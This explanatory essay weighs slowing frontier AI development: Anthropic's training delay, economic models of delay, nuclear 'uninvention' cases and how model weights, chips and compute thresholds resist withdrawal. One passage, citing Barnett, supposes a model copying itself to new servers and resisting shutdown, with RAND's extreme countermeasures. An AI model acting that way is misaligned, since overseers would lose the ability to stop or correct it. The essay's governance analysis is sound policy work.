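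Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

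Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, those six weeks delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company that starts training late can lose sales and its lead over a rival while its researchers keep improving their methods. The model it eventually trains may therefore be better than the one it would have trained in November. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

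Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October share prospectus. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but the prospectus is weak evidence of its exact length.

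The measures differ in how much is settled and who could check them:

| Measure | Status | What is unspecified | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposal for shared standards | The first limit, the safeguards needed to pass it and who would judge them | Nobody yet, without a common test |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposal for a law | What counts as a significantly more capable model | Regulators or embedded evaluators |
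| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary trial | The line between safety research and capabilities research | Embedded evaluators, if they can see how staff use the model |
| Anthropic's training delay | Voluntary | The standard for ending it | Embedded evaluators, in part |

Safety research is particularly hard to separate from capabilities research. A model that finds errors in its successor's training code makes the successor both safer and more capable. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and evaluators like METR could look at how staff classify this work. But they would have no legal power to stop the work, and Anthropic could end the experiment at any time.

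### Why Amodei would not stop

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because the benefits are so large, and because he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да*, he writes in his first essay that he thinks a broad international halt is unlikely soon because countries would struggle to verify it and any of them might break it. He considers common tests, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a ban on clearly dangerous uses more achievable.

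He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks this time would greatly reduce the risk because safety researchers could use it to study how current models go wrong. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down rather than stopping at an earlier stage, but it would also support stopping now to study existing models, unless researchers need more advanced ones to make progress.

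Lifland doubts that one or two years would be enough to make superintelligence safe, and thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on rules based on safety standards, which require contested judgements about each model.

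Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop rather than slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

Some politicians have made similar objections. Representative Ro Khanna responded to the September essay by demanding a ban on self-improving AI, with civil and criminal liability for companies (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). Casar replied to the second essay that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," and pointed to his bill with Sanders (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). That was a little unfair, because Amodei was also asking for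 a law, though one that would allow what Casar wants to ban.

### Incumbents and rivals

Other critics fear that the rules would protect the companies proposing them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to block it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

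Amodei's rules would cover only frontier developers, so most start-ups would not have to comply. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic would have to, and it would have less money than they do for audits and legal advice. The waiting period might instead help such a company. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, it would slow the leader, while a competitor six months behind could use its own new models at once.

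Amodei wants the government to consider antitrust waivers so that companies can agree on safety standards, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). This coordination is more concerning because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. A waiver would be safer if it covered only published standards and a public agency could revoke it.

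Foreign rivals could also gain from an American slowdown, though perhaps less than it first appears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from. This argument is stronger for delayed releases than for limits on research, which would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk does not expect them to eliminate it.

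Neither government has welcomed the idea. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after the first essay, Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

### What delay costs

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones uses a simple model to weigh growth against the risk of extinction. While people use advanced AI, their consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, but each year also carries a 1 per cent risk that everyone dies. They can stop at any time and keep the consumption they have gained. Jones calculated how long they should use the AI.

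At the start, people value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. A 1 per cent risk of death is therefore as bad for them as losing 6 per cent of their consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent they gain, so they continue. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the risk then cancels out the benefit of growth.

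How soon this happens depends on how averse they are to risk, which economists measure by how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. In the less cautious case, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, is then 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when c is about 55. In the more cautious case, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich. The multiple is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is about 1.6.

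| Attitude to risk | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| More cautious | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

Two fairly ordinary attitudes to risk thus lead to very different policies. By the same formulas, the more cautious people would not accept a risk above one in seven, even for unlimited wealth. Jones found that they would accept much more risk if AI also lengthened their lives, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

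In this simple version the risk is the same every year, so waiting before using AI achieves nothing. Amodei's case for slowing down assumes the risk will fall as researchers learn more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included such progress in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. If success raised people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, they would gain on average even with a 97 per cent chance of catastrophe.

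In a simplified version of his reasoning, a safe superintelligence would give everyone then alive an extremely long life. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, so waiting another year makes sense only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | One half | 4 years |
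| 50% | One tenth | 19 years |
| 20% | One fiftieth | None |

The first row is closer to Amodei's view that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the second is closer to Lifland's view that safety needs many years. In the third row, research makes so little progress that waiting causes more deaths than it prevents. Counting future generations as well would lengthen the best delay in all three cases.

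Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn most during that pause because they could study the real system. But a company would have to hold back just when its system was most valuable and its rivals were close behind. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

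## Whether a capability can be taken back: nuclear weapons and AI models

Bostrom's proposal to build superintelligence and then pause before deploying it assumes that people could leave a finished system unused, or withdraw it if something went wrong. Many people think a technology cannot be withdrawn once it exists. A group of American defence scholars, quoted by MacKenzie (1996) in *Knowing Machines*, compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and concluded that nobody could undo either. If the same is true of AI, destroying a banned system, as the Sanders and Casar bill would require, might achieve very little.

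In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a broader version of this claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argued that progress in other fields keeps making a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. AI has already benefited in this way from GPUs, which companies first developed to draw computer graphics.

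Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop, or people might never develop one that they could have. Even if the conjecture is true, it predicts only what people will eventually be able to do, not when they will be able to or whether they will choose to, so it is compatible with a restriction that lasts for decades. It also doesn't rule out people losing an ability they once had.

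### Why a drawing of the bomb was not enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could lose the ability to build the bomb. They defined explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People can store and copy explicit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, so it can die out if nobody practises it.

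Their first evidence came from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had enough plutonium or uranium. The original plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries, but within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the hardest problems were in engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and detonating them at every point almost simultaneously.

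MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on judgement built up through years of testing. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write a secret textbook of everything he knew and found that he couldn't.

Later nuclear programmes provided the third kind of evidence. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with a good description of a working bomb should have been able to build one much faster than the Americans did. None of the early programmes managed it:

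| Country | Time from start to first test | What its designers had from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years (1942–1945) | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 4 years (1945–1949) | A detailed diagram and description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 5 years (1947–1952) | A manual compiled from memory by scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 5 years (1955–1960) | No known design |
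| China | 9 years (about 1955–1964) | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded but legible notes |

The British meant to copy the Nagasaki bomb but had to change the design, and they filled gaps between the explosive charges with adhesive tape. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to make part of it work.

These times include producing the plutonium or uranium, a huge industrial task, so they don't show how long the design alone would have taken. The designers also had a motive to emphasize their own judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and argued that judgement depends on testing. But the researchers point out that the few designers who supported a ban agreed that tacit knowledge was important.

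A secret American exercise in the 1960s suggests that designing a nuclear weapon may not be much of an obstacle. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified information. In about three years they produced a design that experts thought would probably work. However, they never had to build it, and building had delayed the Soviet and British teams.

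MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that after a break of perhaps two generations, a government would almost have to reinvent the bomb. They added that this might be easier than the original invention because everyone would know that the bomb was possible, engineers could learn some of the skills in nuclear power stations or from work on conventional explosives, and a crude device might not need much of the lost skill. They therefore still considered control of plutonium and uranium essential. They expected the loss of skill to slow a secret programme, giving intelligence agencies more time to discover it.

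### Fogbank and South Africa

The United States unintentionally tested part of this theory when it forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 warhead carried by Trident missiles. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and then closed the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more to refurbish old warheads, it had few records of the process and had lost many of the people who knew it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

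The agency built a new plant in Tennessee and tried to find a substitute material but failed. The navy had to delay the start of replacing the old warheads on its submarines with refurbished ones from April 2008 to April 2009, according to Fox News' *Nuclear-Warhead Upgrade Delayed; Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*. The problem added $69 million to the cost, according to Domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009).

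Even complete records might not have been enough. A 2009 Los Alamos article, highlighted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, explains that the original process depended on an impurity. Modern methods cleaned the ingredients better, which removed the chemical that produced the impurity. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have warned anyone.

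Fogbank shows that people can lose a skill within about 20 years, but that a rich government can recover it fairly quickly. The loss of skill probably explains only part of the delay. An analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought poor planning and management were at least as much to blame, and the Arms Control Association also mentions an unrealistic timetable and disputes over safety. The NNSA now considers the new material at least as good as the old. The agency had working warheads to compare the material with and most of the other skills needed to maintain them, while someone trying to rebuild a whole weapon after a long break would have neither.

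South Africa chose to give up complete nuclear weapons. It started its programme in 1971 and had its first bomb by 1979. In 1990 and 1991 it dismantled six bombs and an unfinished seventh, destroyed most of the technical documents and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It revealed all this only in 1993. International inspectors then compared its stock of uranium with the operating records of the plant that had enriched it, and found no sign that any was missing.

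South Africa's nuclear disarmament is the clearest case of a country taking back a dangerous capability, but it depended on unusual circumstances. The government wanted to disarm, its main military threats had receded, and no private business depended on the bombs. South Africa kept enough highly enriched uranium for several more bombs, and its engineers still knew how to make them. Disarming therefore lengthened the time it would need to build a bomb, probably from days to a year or more, but did not make rearmament impossible.

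### What would have to be withdrawn

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes lasting disarmament as "unmaking" a whole system, including its materials, skills and institutions. To withdraw an AI capability, a government would have to deal with model weights, chips, published methods, skilled people and economic dependence, some of which are much easier to withdraw than others.

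The greatest difference between AI and the bomb is that a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and the person running it doesn't need to know how to train it. A drawing of a bomb is useless to someone who can't build one. The lack of tacit knowledge that delayed the Soviet copy of the bomb would therefore delay someone training a new model much more than someone running a stolen one.

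The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download on a gigabit connection. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different chips and in saved checkpoints. A company can delete every copy it knows about, but it can't prove to a rival government that no others exist. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The inspectors in South Africa could calculate how much uranium should have existed, but no similar calculation gives the number of copies of a file.

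In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but other people had already downloaded the files, so Meta could not recall them.

Chips are more like uranium because nobody can copy them, only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and inspectors can count, disable or destroy those they find. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but governments would also have to worry about how many chips are elsewhere.

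Published methods are almost impossible to withdraw. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The suit failed, and MacKenzie and Spinardi report that it drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm parts of it. While researching the case, a student found a secret report on bomb design that officials had mistakenly put on open shelves in the Los Alamos library. A government could still stop researchers from publishing new methods, but it could not check what they told each other.

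The argument about tacit knowledge applies best to **skilled people**. Training a frontier model takes experience in running thousands of chips together and recognizing when a run is going wrong, and research papers leave much of this out. Officials could interview the relatively few people who have this experience. Yet their skills would probably fade slowly, because they could keep practising them on permitted systems, just as a weapons engineer could in a nuclear power station. AI may also reduce the need for such people. A model that could do AI research would contain much of their skill in its weights, so anyone with a copy would have that skill too.

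**Economic dependence** makes a capability hard to withdraw even when removing it is technically easy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI controlled every copy it offered and had already provided a replacement, so this withdrawal should have been easy. A government that ordered hospitals, banks and armies to stop using AI would face far stronger resistance.

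*Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, a Common Dreams essay on disarmament, argues that people can abandon a bad technology without forgetting it, because they stop using things that are no longer useful. This is encouraging for efforts to give up nuclear weapons, whose owners hope never to use them, but much less so for efforts to give up AI that earns money every day. Farmers could do without threshing machines after the riots of 1830 because they lost little by it, but a company that has replaced its accounts department with software would find it more expensive to go back.

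### How governments could lose the option

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty, and assumes a similar system of capped training and monitored chips. He asks whether major governments could still impose such a system if they later decided that AI had become too dangerous. He describes 15 developments that would make this harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each:

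| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Owners learn to deceive the monitoring |
| Training limits | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or gains from longer reasoning | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can operate on its own | | |
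| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; AI power spreads to more countries | Companies lobby successfully; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and some seem open to question. For example, he counts company lobbying as reversible, although an industry that has become rich and essential may keep its influence for a long time.

The developments can also make each other worse. Untracked chips become more dangerous as training methods improve, because each one can do more. A war between the United States and China could end talks on inspections and push both governments to develop AI faster.

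Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes any that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model existed, governments would have to limit training and also monitor the groups of chips that could run it, which are much smaller than those needed for training. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, even extreme measures might fail. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the internet.

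Barnett assumes that existing models fall outside this definition, so people could keep using them. If the help that AI already gives researchers counts as substantial, governments have partly lost the option he wants to preserve.

He gives no date by which governments must act. Nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many, and nobody knows what abilities a model will have until someone trains it, so governments might recognize the point of no return only after passing it. He cites four trends as evidence that governments are running out of time: chips are spreading to more countries, researchers are publishing ways to train models across distant sites, companies are trying to automate AI research, and models keep getting more capable. These trends support his concern, but they don't show how much time governments have left.

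### How quickly a threshold wears out

The effect of better training methods is easier to put into numbers. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by the same factor every year. The time until a threshold has lost a certain amount of its force is then:

years = log(total reduction) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^24 in about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take about 15 months. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

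The last column of the table is for a much larger model, one that takes 10^27 operations to train today, which is Aguirre's cap. It shows when 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave undeclared, could train an equally capable model in a year. Such a cluster can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year at the speed the treaty's drafters assumed.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 | Time until 16 H100s could replace a 10^27 training run |
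|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 6.9 years |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 1.9 years |

A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, but cutting it tenfold every year or two would soon bring universities and small companies under the rule, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. At the highest estimate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 3,600 in the two years a legislature might take to amend a law.

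The estimates vary so much partly because researchers measure different things. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given score at predicting text had halved about every eight months, close to a threefold reduction each year. Their measure leaves out later training in reasoning. Estimates that include it can be much higher, though they depend heavily on which tests researchers choose.

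The table may also exaggerate the danger from small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that much of the measured progress came from changes, such as the transformer, that save the most computation in large models. Someone with 16 chips would then gain less than the measured average. A treaty should also slow progress, because researchers could not test new ideas in large training runs. Even so, at the lowest estimate a fixed cap would lose most of its effect within a few years, so a restriction meant to last decades would also have to slow research.

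### How far open-weight models trail

A government may not discover that a model is dangerous until after its release. If only one company holds the weights, the government can order that company to stop offering the model. But the order would not protect people for long if someone else had published a model with the same ability.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the gap at about a year. ChinaTalk more recently estimated that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, which is also a rough guide because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. All of these estimates depend on benchmarks and probably understate the gap in practice, since a model trained on another model's answers can do well on familiar tests but worse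 on unfamiliar work.

The gap can be short even for a major advance. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched o1 at mathematics, the following January. A government that had noticed a dangerous ability in o1 at its release would have had four months to act before anyone could download a comparable model, too little time for most legislatures to pass a law.

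Once a model has been published, a recall would work only for some purposes. A government could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model, which would deter most casual users. That might be enough for a law like Illinois's, which is meant to keep AI therapy off the market, but not if one determined group could use the model to make a biological weapon.

Such a group would be hard to find, because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest open-weight models. The draft treaty would let people keep a cluster of that size without declaring it, and that cluster could run the kind of model that governments would most want to recall.

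The gap between the best private models and the best open-weight models depends partly on policy. Few companies can afford to train models near the frontier, and each chooses whether to publish the weights. The gap would widen if governments required a safety test before publication, or if Chinese companies began to keep their best models private. Open-weight models let universities and small companies study and adapt AI without depending on a few large suppliers, and they would lose some of that freedom even if most of the models they wanted were harmless.

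### Preventing the next model

Supporters of restrictions reply that a model nobody has trained has no copies to recall. Governments would struggle to remove today's models from circulation, but they could still prevent much larger ones, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and people with rare skills. Supporters therefore see the difficulty of withdrawing a model as a reason to restrict training early, and they think the objection that nobody can uninvent AI applies only to models that already exist. Nuclear policy has worked similarly. People still know how nuclear physics works, but governments have helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine by controlling uranium and plutonium.

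Barnett recommends measures that would keep this possibility open without halting anything yet. Governments would locate existing AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They would also limit the spread of chip-making equipment, fund research on monitoring, and require companies to report dangerous abilities and incidents. He considers the drawbacks relatively small. But cloud companies would gain customers, and people who wanted to use AI privately would have to trust those companies and the government monitoring them.

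The argument for restricting training early is that a government can lift a restriction it imposed too soon, but cannot retrieve a model's weights if it acts too late. But lifting the restriction would not bring back people who died because it delayed a treatment, and the restriction may be hard to end once agencies and treaties depend on it. The argument could also justify a restriction at almost any level of AI capability, since there is no clear signal of when the danger begins.

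Prevention also becomes much harder if a secret project can use published models to look for better training methods, because each improvement would shrink the training run that inspectors had to detect. Governments could still prevent the largest systems for a while, but they could no longer safely use the low estimates in the table to judge how long they had, because those estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research.
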